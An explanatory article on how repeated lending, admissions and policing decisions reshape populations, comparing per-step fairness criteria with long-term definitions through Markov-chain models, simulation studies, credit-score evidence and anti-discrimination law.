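# Per-step and long-term fairness in repeated decisions, and what it takes to keep a fair state

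## Repeated decisions about groups of people

When a bank lends every year, its earlier decisions affect its later applicants. A borrower who repaid last year's loan returns with a higher credit score, one who defaulted returns with a lower one, and an applicant who was turned down returns little changed or does not return. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies a hypothetical bank of this kind, which has become the usual example in research on long-term fairness. That research covers institutions that repeatedly make decisions about members of different social groups and change those groups by doing so. Colleges and employers do this too, though often indirectly. A college seldom sees the same applicant twice, but its admissions decisions this year can affect how next year's applicants prepare.

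Per-step fairness requires the decisions in every round to meet a criterion, judged on the applicants as they are in that round. Long-term fairness applies a criterion to the condition in which the population settles, or to the whole course it takes. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) illustrates the difference with a music school that admits violinists each year. An observer can ask whether the committee gave this year's applicants their due, and also how admissions affect the students' later development and, through them, the community around the school. The distinction leaves open whether the school, or the bank, should be responsible for each year's decisions or for the condition they lead to, and whether securing one kind of fairness also secures the other.

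### The basic terms

A *group* is a set of people who share an attribute, such as sex or race, that the models treat as fixed for life. Each person has a *score*, a number that sums up what the institution knows about them. A person is *qualified* if they would succeed once accepted, for instance by repaying the loan or finishing the degree. The institution sees the score and has to infer whether the person is qualified. Most models treat qualification as a yes or no, and a group's *qualification rate* is the share of its members who are qualified.

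A *policy* is the rule that sets each applicant's chance of acceptance. It may depend on the score and, where the law allows, on the group. A *myopic policy* maximizes the expected gain from the current round and ignores later ones. Suppose a bank earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default. It then expects to gain from a loan whenever the chance of repayment is above 4/5, so a myopic bank lends to everyone above the score at which applicants reach that chance. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) proves that the best myopic policy is such a cut-off as long as applicants with higher scores are more likely to be qualified. This remains true when the bank must also satisfy one of the common fairness criteria, but each group may then need its own cut-off.

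The *state* is the distribution of scores or qualifications in each group at a given time. If each person is either qualified or not, the state of two groups is a pair of qualification rates, one for each group.

Two criteria for the decisions themselves come up throughout the literature. *Demographic parity* asks for equal acceptance rates in all groups. *Equal opportunity*, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, asks for equal acceptance rates among the qualified members of all groups. For two groups A and B, the two conditions are:

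Demographic parity: P(accepted | A) = P(accepted | B)

Equal opportunity: P(accepted | qualified, A) = P(accepted | qualified, B)

Demographic parity and equal opportunity can conflict even when a bank makes no mistakes. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 60 in A and 30 in B would repay. A bank with perfect foresight lends to exactly those 90. This satisfies equal opportunity, because every qualified applicant gets a loan, but it violates demographic parity, because the bank approves 60 percent of A and 30 percent of B. To reach parity with the same number of loans, it would have to make 45 in each group, refusing 15 people in A who would have repaid and lending to 15 in B who would default. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection to parity. They also object that a bank can satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages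 match.

Equal opportunity is hard to check in practice, because the bank learns who was qualified only from the loans it makes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that if the bank checks the criterion on those borrowers alone, the measured gap is zero under any policy. Everyone in that pool was accepted, so the acceptance rate among the qualified is 100 percent in each group. To measure the real gap, the bank also needs to estimate how the rejected applicants would have done.

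Both criteria also leave open where the 60 and the 30 came from, and what the figures will be next year.

### From single decisions to feedback

Economists studied the long-term effects of such decisions well before computer scientists did. *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2018) traces this research back to Kenneth Arrow's 1973 work on statistical discrimination. Foster and Vohra made an economic case for affirmative action in 1992. In Coate and Loury's 1993 model, workers choose whether to invest in becoming qualified and employers set the minimum test result they will accept, so the employers' standard and the workers' qualifications affect each other.

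Machine learning research on fairness began with a fixed population and a single round of decisions. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the work that followed. Researchers first studied pipelines, where one applicant passes through several decisions, such as a shortlist and then a job offer. Others studied bandit problems, in which a decision-maker learns over many rounds whom to choose but sees results only for the choices it makes. In most of that work the population stays fixed. Reinforcement learning, where each action changes the situation in which the next is taken, allowed researchers to model a population that responds to decisions. Liu and colleagues then followed the bank through one round of feedback and found that criteria meant to protect a group can leave it worse off. Since 2020, a more general framework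 called performative prediction has covered any case in which using a model changes the data it is later applied to.

Current work builds on all of these. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, let the pool of applicants react too, so a group that the lender keeps refusing gradually stops applying. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer policy would have been better for the lender itself, with each policy evaluated on the population it produces.

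### Markov chains

Following a population over many rounds takes a rule that turns this year's state into next year's. The usual tool is a *Markov chain*, a process that moves at random among a set of positions, where the chance of each move depends on the present position and on nothing earlier. In lending the positions might be credit scores. The chances of the various moves are the *transition probabilities*. (Textbooks call the positions themselves "states". In what follows a state is always the distribution of a whole group over them.)

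Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, show how a policy enters such a chain. A person's next score depends on the present score, on whether the bank lends and on whether the person is able to repay. For someone who now has score x, the chance of having score k next year is a sum over the possible decisions d and outcomes y:

P(x → k) = Σ P(d | x) · P(y | x) · P(k | x, d, y)

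The first factor is the policy, the second is the chance of repayment at that score, and the third describes how scores change after loans and repayments. A bank that changes its policy therefore changes the transition probabilities, and so the group's future scores. Each group has its own chain because any of the three factors may differ between groups.

A chain with two positions is enough to show how this works. Let every person have either good or poor credit, with these chances from one year to the next:

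| | Good next year | Poor next year |
|---|---|---|
| Good now | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Poor now | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If 20 percent of a group has good credit one year, the share the next year is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.40. It then rises to 0.50, 0.55 and 0.575, closing half of the remaining distance to 0.60 each year. If everyone in the group starts with good credit, the share falls to 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65, and also approaches 0.60.

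The share of the group with good credit stops changing once it is 0.60. At each step, a fifth of the 60 percent with good credit lose it, and three tenths of the 40 percent with poor credit gain it. Both changes amount to 12 percent of the group, so the shares stay the same even though individuals keep moving between good and poor credit. A distribution that the transition probabilities leave unchanged is a *stationary distribution*. It satisfies μ = μP, where μ is the list of shares and P is the table of transition probabilities.

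Both starting points lead to the same place because of two properties of the table. Every position can be reached from every other, and the chain does not run in a fixed cycle. A finite chain with both properties approaches the same stationary distribution from any start. If nobody ever changed credit standing, the first property would fail, every distribution would be stationary, and the group would stay where it began. If everybody switched every year, the second property would fail. A group that started at 20 percent would then alternate between 20 and 80 percent forever and never reach an even split, even though an even split would be stationary.

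Stationary means only that the shares repeat. Two groups can each sit at a stationary distribution with a wide gap between them.

### A model with two groups

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, divide models in this field into two kinds. In the first, people's scores change, but the chance of success at any given score stays fixed. In the second, the qualifications themselves change. The two-group model below is of the second kind and does not use scores.

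Groups A and B are equally large, and each person is either qualified or not. In every round the institution accepts people by lottery, so that all members of a group have the same chance p, which is therefore also the group's acceptance rate. Between one round and the next:

- a qualified person stays qualified with probability 0.9;
- an unqualified person becomes qualified with probability m = 0.1 + c·p, where c is 0.3 in group A and 0.1 in group B.

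The number c is how much acceptance raises an unqualified person's chance of being qualified next time. That chance is 0.1 for someone who loses the lottery. For someone who wins, it is 0.4 in A and 0.2 in B, so c is 0.3 in A and 0.1 in B. Averaging over winners and losers gives (1 − p) × 0.1 + p × (0.1 + c), which is 0.1 + c·p.

Now let q be the share of a group that is qualified. Next round's qualified people are those who stayed qualified, 0.9q, plus those who became so, m(1 − q). Hence:

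next q = 0.9q + m(1 − q) = m + (0.9 − m)q

If p stays the same from round to round, so does m, and each group is a two-position Markov chain like the one above. Setting next q equal to q gives the share at which it settles:

q = m / (m + 0.1)

An *equilibrium* is a state that repeats itself under the current policy. This formula gives each group's equilibrium for any acceptance rate. With a fixed lottery, the equilibrium is the stationary distribution. The case of a bank that recalculates its cut-offs every year is less simple, because the policy changes with the state and the transition probabilities change with the policy.

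Similar models exist in the literature. Mouzannar and colleagues also calculate the next round's qualified share from the people who stay qualified and the people who become qualified, with both depending on the group's selection rates. They assume that the two groups respond identically, because demographic parity already presupposes groups that differ only in their present qualifications. Zhang and colleagues allow the responses to differ. Their transition probabilities are meant to capture everything that affects a person's progress, including the effort required and the support of a community, and there is little reason to expect these to be equal between groups with different histories. The two-group model also allows different responses, but only through c. For example, a loan of the same size may help a borrower more if they have family savings.

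No bank lends by lottery, but a lottery makes per-step fairness easy to guarantee. Because it ignores qualification, it accepts a group's qualified members at the same rate p as the whole group. If A and B have equal p, demographic parity and equal opportunity both hold in every round, whatever the qualification rates. Hardt and colleagues mention that decisions made without regard to features, group or score trivially satisfy even a stricter criterion than equal opportunity, one that also requires equal acceptance rates among the unqualified. They set such decisions aside because a lender wants good predictions. The lack of prediction is useful for studying what fair decisions do to a population, because if the groups end up unequal under an equal lottery, neither a biased score nor the choice of one criterion over the other can be the cause.

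The model's simplicity makes it less realistic. The figures 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3 are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not taken from a data set. The model also leaves out any harm from acceptance, so an unqualified borrower can only gain from a loan. In Liu and colleagues' example, the bank's customers can default and end up worse off.

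## How decisions change the population

Liu and colleagues express the effect of a loan on credit scores as the expected change for a person who has score x and gets the loan:

Δ(x) = c₊ · ρ(x) + c₋ · (1 − ρ(x))

Here ρ(x) is the chance that someone with score x repays, c₊ is the number of points they gain if they repay, and c₋, which is negative, is the change if they default. In their simulations, Liu and colleagues set c₊ to 75 and c₋ to −150, on a scale from 300 to 850. An applicant with a 90 percent chance of repaying then gains 52.5 points on average from a loan. At 70 percent the average gain is 7.5 points, and at 50 percent the average loss is 37.5 points. The average change is positive only when the chance of repaying is above two thirds.

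The bank in the earlier example breaks even on applicants with a four-fifths chance of repaying. It therefore refuses those whose chance is between two thirds and four fifths, although a loan would raise their scores on average. Below two thirds, a loan would lower an applicant's score on average.

For the average score of a whole group, the change is

Δμ = Σ π(x) · τ(x) · Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the chance that the bank accepts them. Suppose half of a group has a 90 percent chance of repaying and the other half a 50 percent chance. Lending to the first half alone raises the group's average by 26.25 points. Lending to everyone raises it by only 7.5.

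Rejected applicants add nothing to this sum because Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves the score unchanged. They mention that a refused application can lower a score slightly in reality, and they show how to add a second function for rejected applicants. Without that function, refusal harms a group only relative to other groups. A group whose creditworthy members are often refused loans falls behind a group whose members get loans and repay them.

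### Qualifications

A borrower's credit score can rise without the borrower becoming more likely to repay. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) separates decisions that change a person from decisions that change only what the institution can observe about the person. It puts the rise in a credit score after a repaid loan in the second category. Liu and colleagues' model cannot represent this distinction because repayment in it depends on the score, so a borrower who gains 75 points also becomes more likely to repay the next loan.

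In Zhang and colleagues' model, by contrast, the qualification changes from round to round, and the score is only a sign of it. Four probabilities describe the change. Each is the chance of being qualified in the next round, given whether the person is qualified now (the first index) and whether the institution accepts them (the second). The values in brackets are from the two-group model.

| | Rejected | Accepted |
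|---|---|---|
| Unqualified now | T₀₀ (0.1) | T₀₁ (0.4 in A, 0.2 in B) |
| Qualified now | T₁₀ (0.9) | T₁₁ (0.9) |

If the institution accepts a share a of the qualified and a share b of the unqualified, the group's qualification rate q becomes

next q = [(1 − a)·T₁₀ + a·T₁₁] · q + [(1 − b)·T₀₀ + b·T₀₁] · (1 − q)

Under a lottery, a and b are equal, and the model reduces to the two-group model. A bank with an informative score accepts qualified people more often, so a is larger than b. Acceptance in the two-group model helps only the unqualified, so a bank that could screen perfectly would accept only qualified people and help no one. Both groups would settle at 50 percent qualified, which is lower than under any lottery that accepts some people.

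Acceptance can also make people less likely to be qualified later. Zhang and colleagues describe two opposing effects. An accepted person may get better resources or feel encouraged, which they call the "leg-up" effect, or may see less reason to keep improving, which they call "lack of motivation". The leg-up effect dominates when T₀₁ ≥ T₀₀ and T₁₁ ≥ T₁₀, and lack of motivation dominates when both inequalities go the other way. One effect may also dominate among the qualified and the other among the unqualified, and in those mixed cases small changes in the numbers can reverse the results.

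Suppose the chances of becoming qualified in group A are swapped, so that an unqualified person who loses the lottery has a 0.4 chance and one who wins has only a 0.1 chance. At an acceptance rate of 50 percent, the group still settles at 71 percent qualified. If the institution raises the acceptance rate to 80 percent, the qualified share rises to 77 percent in the original group but falls to 62 percent in the altered one. Because both groups settle at the same qualification rate under 50 percent acceptance, that rate alone can't show which effect an increase would have.

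Zhang and colleagues illustrate how the four probabilities can differ between groups with the example of college applicants who sit an entrance test. Wealthier families can pay for more preparation after a rejection, so T₀₀ is higher for their children. People in the model react only to the decision they have just received. The model leaves out the effort people make in response to a standard they expect to face, which is central to economic models of employers' beliefs and workers' investment.

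### Who applies

In both models so far, everyone stays in the pool. In practice, people who expect a refusal may stop applying, which changes the set of applicants even if nobody's score or qualification has changed. Pagan and colleagues illustrate this with voice assistants that understand native speakers better than non-native speakers. Non-native speakers stop using the product, the company then collects speech mainly from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for non-native speakers.

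Eutopia, the lending simulator that Palit and colleagues built, has an explicit rule for this. The rate at which a group applies at time t is

λ(t) = f(μ) + α · Σ e^(−β(t − tⱼ))

The first term rises with the group's average wealth μ relative to the whole population. The second adds a contribution for each loan the lender has approved in that group, where tⱼ is the approval time. This kind of rule is called a Hawkes process, in which past events temporarily raise the rate of new ones. Palit and colleagues set α to 0.3 and β to 2 for both groups, and each round of decisions lasts half a unit of time. An approval therefore adds 0.3 to the rate at first, 0.11 one round later and less than 0.01 after four rounds.

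With these settings, encouragement fades quickly and any lasting effect has to come through wealth. A borrower who repays becomes wealthier, which raises the group's average, and its members apply more often. A default costs the lender money but doesn't change the borrower's wealth. Palit and colleagues use equal values of α and β so that any difference in application rates comes from the lender's policy. In their simulation, the policy accounts for only part of the difference, because the men in their data start out wealthier than the women and so apply more from the beginning.

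An acceptance rate counts only people who applied. A lender can therefore satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity among its applicants while one group gradually leaves the applicant pool, as women did in some of Palit and colleagues' simulations.

### What goes into the records

An institution's decisions can also change its data without changing the people it judges. It sees outcomes only for those it accepts, so the sample it uses to estimate everyone's abilities is no longer representative.

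Suppose a bank lends only to applicants with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. It estimates that applicants in group B with a score of 640 have a 75 percent chance, but the true figure is 85 percent. The bank refuses them all, so it never sees the repayments that would reveal its mistake. If it had overestimated their chance of repaying instead, it would have made the loans, counted the defaults, and corrected its estimate. Underestimates of a group can therefore last much longer than overestimates.

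A second bias appears when decision-makers know something that the data leave out. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and 70 of them would repay. A loan officer interviews them and picks 50, of whom 45 repay. The bank's records show a 90 percent repayment rate at that score, so a model fitted to those records will overestimate repayment among the next 100 such applicants. If the officer had chosen by score alone, the recorded rate would have been about 70 percent, and the bank would have lacked repayment data only for the scores it refused.

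Policing adds a further complication, because the police partly decide what enters the records by choosing where to look. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated this for Baltimore. They took real crime records from the city and let three algorithms place officers in its neighborhoods each day for 300 days from January 2019. Each officer in a neighborhood has a chance p of noticing a given crime there, so k officers detect it with probability

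P(detected) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each officer independently has a 50 percent chance of detecting any given crime, and two neighborhoods have 100 crimes each, police detect about 88 crimes in the neighborhood with three officers and 50 in the one with a single officer. An algorithm that treats those figures as crime rates sends even more officers to the first neighborhood. Reports from residents reduce this effect but don't eliminate it. If residents report 40 percent of crimes in both neighborhoods, and each crime is counted once, the records show about 93 crimes in the first and 70 in the second.

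In the simulation, the crimes stay the same wherever the officers go, so patrols can affect later predictions only through the records. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol, a commercial system that gives more weight to recent crimes nearby, with two versions of hot spots policing, which maps where past crimes were densest. One version used the last month of records and the other a year or more. They ran all three in eight settings, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted. Officers became less evenly spread over the neighborhoods in all eight settings under PredPol, in six with the one-month map and in three with the longer one.

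Semsar and colleagues still found PredPol the fairest of the three on average in most settings, whether they compared Black neighborhoods with White ones or individual neighborhoods with each other. Its allocation of officers drifted toward Black neighborhoods when it used only records of aggravated assault, and mostly toward White neighborhoods when it used records of all crimes. In an earlier, much-cited simulation of drug crime in Oakland, police had concentrated in minority and low-income areas.

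The real pattern of crime in Baltimore also changed during the 300 days, so the drift doesn't measure feedback alone. Semsar and colleagues also had to treat the city's records as the complete set of crimes, although earlier patrols had influenced those records. Officers in their simulation never deter crime. If they did, the decisions would change the population as well as the data.

Biased records usually become harmful, even when the people they describe stay the same at first. Lenders and police use those records to decide the next round of loans or patrols, and these decisions affect people.

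### Combining the steps

The transition formula from Rateike and colleagues, given earlier, follows from the ordinary rules of probability and one assumption. A person with score x gets a decision d, has an outcome y and moves to score k. Adding up all the ways of reaching k gives

P(x → k) = Σ P(d, y, k | x)

and splitting each term into successive steps gives

P(x → k) = Σ P(d | x) · P(y | x, d) · P(k | x, d, y)

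So far this holds for any process. Rateike and colleagues then replace P(y | x, d) with P(y | x), so the second factor becomes a repayment rate that does not depend on the decision. This replacement is valid if, among people of the same group and score, the decision does not depend on their ability to repay and does not affect it. The loan officer in the interview example violates the first condition. Pagan and colleagues describe a violation of the second, in which a lender charges a risky applicant a higher interest rate and the higher payments make default more likely.

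Suppose an applicant has a score of 600 and a 70 percent chance of repaying, and the bank accepts half of all applicants at that score. With Liu and colleagues' figures, the applicant's score rises to 675 with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, falls to 450 with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and otherwise stays at 600. The average change is 3.75 points, half of the 7.5 points that Δ(x) gives for an accepted applicant at this score. Δ(x) is the average score change for accepted applicants, while the formula gives the probability of each new score.

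Repeating the calculation for every score gives a group's table of transition probabilities. If only 60 percent of group B members with a score of 600 can repay, the same policy moves 30 percent of those members up and 20 percent down, and their average score falls by 7.5 points.

Two further assumptions turn the table into a Markov chain that can run for many rounds. One is that a person's prospects depend only on their present score, so someone who has climbed back to 600 after a default has the same prospects as someone who has just reached 600 for the first time. This assumption fails in Eutopia, because past approvals affect who applies. The fix is mathematically easy, since the fading contributions of all past approvals add up to one number per group, which could be included in the state along with the score. Palit and colleagues object that a lender cannot observe how likely people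 are to apply, and that a group that has stopped applying generates no data for estimating it.

The other assumption is that repayment rates and score changes at each score stay fixed over time. Rateike and colleagues need this because they want to estimate both from past data, possibly another lender's, and then work out where a policy leads before anyone adopts it. The policy must stay fixed too. But they point out that a decision's effect can take three to six years to become visible for a university degree and up to thirty for a loan, so ten rounds may cover decades. Liu and colleagues studied only one round for a similar reason, since changes in the economy may outweigh anything the bank does over longer periods.

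### What has been measured

Most of the numbers in these models are assumptions. Liu and colleagues took their score distributions and repayment rates from 301,536 American credit scores, but they chose the score changes of +75 and −150 themselves. Zhang and colleagues also started from real data but simulated the transitions, trying 125 sets of transition probabilities in one experiment.

Score changes are the easiest part to check. *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that borrowers who newly appeared as at least 90 days late on a student loan in early 2025 lost an average of 74 points if their scores had been below 620, 140 if between 620 and 719, and 177 if higher. The single penalty of 150 is about right for the middle group but twice the loss of the lowest.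 If the gain from repayment stayed at 75, a loan would raise the scores of low-scoring applicants on average if their chance of repaying was above about 50 percent, while high-scoring applicants would need a chance above about 70 percent. Rateike and colleagues' formula can accommodate such differences because its third factor depends on the present score.

The same episode shows that transition probabilities can change even if borrowers and lenders behave as before. The US government paused student loan payments during the pandemic and required them again from autumn 2023, but credit bureaus received no reports of missed payments for another year. Missing payments in early 2024 therefore left a borrower's score unchanged, while doing so a year later could lower it by over 100 points. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026),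 the average score of borrowers who went on to default fell from 567 to 476 between the third quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025. A default typically stays on the credit record for seven years, so lenders can see more of a person's past than the current score.

These figures describe people who fell behind, so they don't show how a loan affects the average borrower. A randomized trial by Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022), reported in *Credit building or credit crumbling?*, comes closer to measuring that effect. It studied a "credit builder loan" at a credit union in St. Louis. The lender puts $600 in a locked account, the customer makes twelve monthly payments of about $54, and each payment releases $50. The lender risks almost nothing, but credit bureaus record the payments like those on any installment loan. The researchers randomly assigned more than 1,500 interested members either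 to the usual sign-up or to one that also required an online course, though staff did not enforce the requirement. Thirty percent of the first group and 12 percent of the second took the loan, and the researchers used this difference to estimate the loan's effects.

The loan had no average effect on credit scores, but it had opposite effects on different members. After six months, members with the least installment borrowing at the start had gained an estimated 15 points, and those with the most had lost 17. The second group had fallen behind more often, probably mostly on loans they already had. A report by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator that funded the trial, found a wider gap, with the loan's effect 60 points higher for people without existing debt than for people with it.

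This is evidence that acceptance can make people worse at repaying, for a reason that Zhang and colleagues' two effects do not cover. The borrowers apparently took on more than they could manage, rather than losing the motive to pay. It also suggests that the score leaves out how much a person already has to repay, which affects what happens next. The evidence is limited because a credit builder loan gives the customer no money in advance and the trial covered only people who wanted to improve their credit.

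The trial also shows a problem with estimating transition probabilities from past data. Among members with the usual sign-up, the scores of those who took the loan improved by 11 points relative to the scores of those who did not. Since the loan had no average effect, Burke and colleagues conclude that people whose scores were already going to improve were more likely to take it. An analyst with only the lender's records could easily have mistaken those 11 points for a leg-up effect.

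There is less evidence on how a lender's policy affects people's decisions to apply, and Palit and colleagues found no standard dataset for estimating this response. Credit datasets usually come from a single acceptance rule at a single time, so researchers cannot use them to tell how many people would have applied under another rule. A live experiment would mean using rules that the researchers expect to harm some groups, which Palit and colleagues consider ethically indefensible and incompatible with fair-lending law. They therefore chose the strength and duration of applicants' response by hand.

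## Fairness at every step and fairness in the long term defined

Demographic parity and equal opportunity each compare two rates in a single round. If decisions change the population, those rates describe different people every round, so a fairness requirement must also specify which rounds it covers and how to combine them.

### Fairness in every round

Per-step fairness applies the criterion to each round separately. Over H rounds, the two criteria become:

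Demographic parity: Pₜ(accepted | A) = Pₜ(accepted | B) for every t = 1, …, H

Equal opportunity: Pₜ(accepted | qualified, A) = Pₜ(accepted | qualified, B) for every t = 1, …, H

The subscript t means that the rates in round 5 are those of the population that the first four rounds of decisions produced. A pair of cut-offs that equalizes acceptance rates this year may fail next year because the scores will have changed. The institution has to recalculate its cut-offs each round or use a rule that works for any population, such as a lottery that gives everyone the same chance. Accepting everyone also satisfies both criteria in every round, so an institution can always meet the requirement if it is willing to bear the losses.

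The requirement leaves open what the institution is trying to achieve. If Rₜ is its expected gain in round t, it could plan in two ways:

Myopic: in each round, maximize Rₜ, subject to the criterion in that round

Far-sighted: maximize R₁ + R₂ + … + R_H, subject to the criterion in every round

Zhang and colleagues studied myopic institutions. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2023) kept the fairness constraint but studied far-sighted institutions in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*.

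In the two-group model, how far ahead an institution plans can determine whether it accepts everyone or nobody. Suppose the institution gains 1 from each qualified person it accepts and loses 1 from each unqualified person, and 40 percent of each group is qualified at the start. It must use the same lottery for both groups. It would lose 20 for every 100 people it accepted in the first round, so a myopic institution accepts nobody. The qualified share then rises toward 50 percent but never reaches it, so the institution keeps refusing everyone. If it accepted everyone instead, the qualified share of the whole population would rise to 54 percent in the second round and 62 percent in the third. Per 100 people, it would lose 20, then gain 8, then gain about 24, so an institution that plans for three rounds does better by accepting everyone. Both institutions satisfy demographic parity and equal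 opportunity in every round, because each treats everyone the same.

A far-sighted institution has to know the transition probabilities or learn them. Deng and colleagues' algorithm estimates them by counting past transitions, and it allows a small gap between the groups that shrinks as the data accumulate. They prove a bound on the average violation per round that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of episodes, where an episode is one complete run of H rounds, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many episodes. They tested the algorithm on simulated borrowers based on American credit scores, with eight rounds per episode. The violation settled at a stable level and varied less between repetitions than with planners that were only penalized for unequal rates.

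The simulation ran for about 260,000 episodes, far more than any lender could observe in sequence, though each can include many borrowers. Deng and colleagues also assume that the training data show whether each person was qualified, which a real lender doesn't learn about the people it rejects. An institution that learns while making decisions can therefore expect to violate per-step fairness to some extent, even if it sincerely adopts the requirement.

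The main argument for per-step fairness is that it protects the people who are present now. Someone whom the bank wrongly refuses this year is harmed this year, whatever happens to the group later. Per-step fairness is also easier to check. An auditor can test demographic parity using only this year's applications and decisions. Any claim about a policy's long-term effects depends on transition probabilities, which can change without warning, as they did when American credit bureaus stopped receiving reports of missed student loan payments.

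### What the law tests

Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, define short-term fairness as equal outcomes, or equal performance of the policy, within the cohort that takes part in a given period. They want it to hold throughout, even while the algorithm is being trained, because laws against employment discrimination may require it.

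American employment law mostly evaluates selections one at a time. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted guidelines that treated a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hired 60 percent of applicants from group A and 45 percent from group B would have a ratio of 0.75, which is below the threshold. This test is a loose form of demographic parity. Failing it does not prove a violation, since the employer can still defend its method as necessary for the job. An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give such claims low priority, but the order cannot repeal the statute behind them, and individuals can still sue under that statute.

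The US Supreme Court has also considered whether a good overall result can excuse an unequal step. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Connecticut used a written test to decide which employees it would consider for promotion. About 54 percent of Black candidates and 80 percent of white candidates passed. The state then promoted 23 percent of all the Black candidates and 14 percent of the white ones. The court held that these final figures were no defense against claims by Black employees who had failed the test, because the law protects individuals as well as groups. The case concerned two stages of one selection rather than two different years, but its reasoning offers little support for making up for this year's rejections by favoring other members of the same group next year.

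Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment and college admissions. This duty doesn't cover a lender that uses the same fixed model for years, even if its refusals change the population. The Act also doesn't specify what condition groups should end up in. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

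### Five meanings of "long-term"

Researchers use "long-term fairness" for several different requirements. Let Gₜ be the gap in round t, meaning group A's figure minus group B's, for whichever quantity is supposed to be equal. Per-step fairness requires Gₜ = 0 in every round. The long-term requirements are:

| What has to be fair | Condition |
|---|---|
| The last state | G_T = 0 in a chosen final round T |
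| The limit | Gₜ approaches 0 as t grows |
| The stationary distribution | The gap is 0 when each group is at a distribution with μ = μP |
| The long-run average | (G₁ + … + G_T) / T approaches 0 as T grows |
| The discounted sum | G₁ + γG₂ + γ²G₃ + … = 0, with γ between 0 and 1 |

Hu and colleagues judge long-term fairness by whether the groups have equal distributions of features, such as credit scores, at the end of the evaluation period. The result depends on when that period ends. Rateike and colleagues compared two lending policies over 200 simulated rounds, one designed to maximize profit under equal opportunity and the other to maximize the repayment rate. In one setting, the repayment policy was the less unfair of the two for about 40 rounds and then became highly unfair. Someone who compared the policies at round 30 would therefore have preferred the one that was less fair in the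 end.

Rateike and colleagues require the stationary distribution to be fair. If the policy is fixed and the chain converges, the stationary distribution is also the limit, and the long-run average approaches the same value. The three requirements then agree, but they can differ when the chain cycles or the policy keeps changing.

The long-run average suits goals that nobody can meet all the time. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Term Resource Allocation Fairness in Average Markov Decision Process (AMDP) Environment*, take the example of a company that wants a racially diverse workforce. Since employees resign unpredictably, the company can't guarantee diversity every day, but it can aim for diversity on, say, 90 percent of days. Each condition s of the workforce has a long-run frequency νₛ, and the policy is fair if νₛ ≥ ρₛ for every s, where ρₛ is a minimum frequency chosen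 in advance. This definition allows occasional bad periods, and even a very long one at the start, because a finite number of unfair rounds doesn't change an infinite average.

A discounted sum gives early rounds the most weight. Suppose A starts 20 percentage points ahead and the gap halves every round. The limit and the long-run average of the gap are both zero, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted sum is about 36 points in A's favor. To bring it to zero, the institution would have to put B ahead later. The discounted sum can also be zero when the gap never closes. With the same γ, it is exactly zero if A leads by 9 points in the first round and B leads by 1 point in every later round.

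In both the average and the discounted sum, a gap in one direction cancels a gap in the other. If the institution instead adds up the sizes of the gaps, the total is zero only if every gap is zero, which is per-step fairness. The survey by Gohar and colleagues includes both kinds of measure. Return parity requires the total discounted rewards of two groups to be nearly equal, while another approach minimizes the sum of the violations in each round. The survey lists the tension between per-step and cumulative fairness among the questions that need more study.

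Rates raise a further complication, because the average of several yearly rates can differ from the rate for all the years together. Suppose a bank makes these loans to qualified applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Year 2 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Both years | 28 of 110 (25%) | 82 of 110 (75%) |

Equal opportunity holds in both years, yet a qualified applicant from B was three times as likely to get a loan over the whole period, because most of B's qualified applicants applied in the second year, when the bank was less strict. The Equal Long-term Benefit Rate, one of the measures in Gohar and colleagues' survey, compares the groups' rates in the bottom row. Each rate is everything a group received over the whole period divided by everything it could have claimed. Deng and colleagues suggest extending their method with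 a similar total for equal opportunity. Whether the difference in the bottom row is unfair depends on why the bank was stricter in the first year. If credit was scarce for everyone that year, the bank treated each year's applicants alike, and B's were lucky in when they applied. If the bank loosened its standard because more of the applicants now came from B, it favored B, and the yearly figures don't show it.

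### Fairness that depends on history

These definitions all start from a gap measured in each round. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from what each party has received so far. In its example, an organization has 80,000 doses of vaccine for two countries and ships 20,000 a month. It can send the first two shipments to A and the last two to B, or split each shipment equally. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses either way, but under the first plan A is ahead by 20,000 doses after one month, 40,000 after two and 20,000 after three, and people in B may die waiting.

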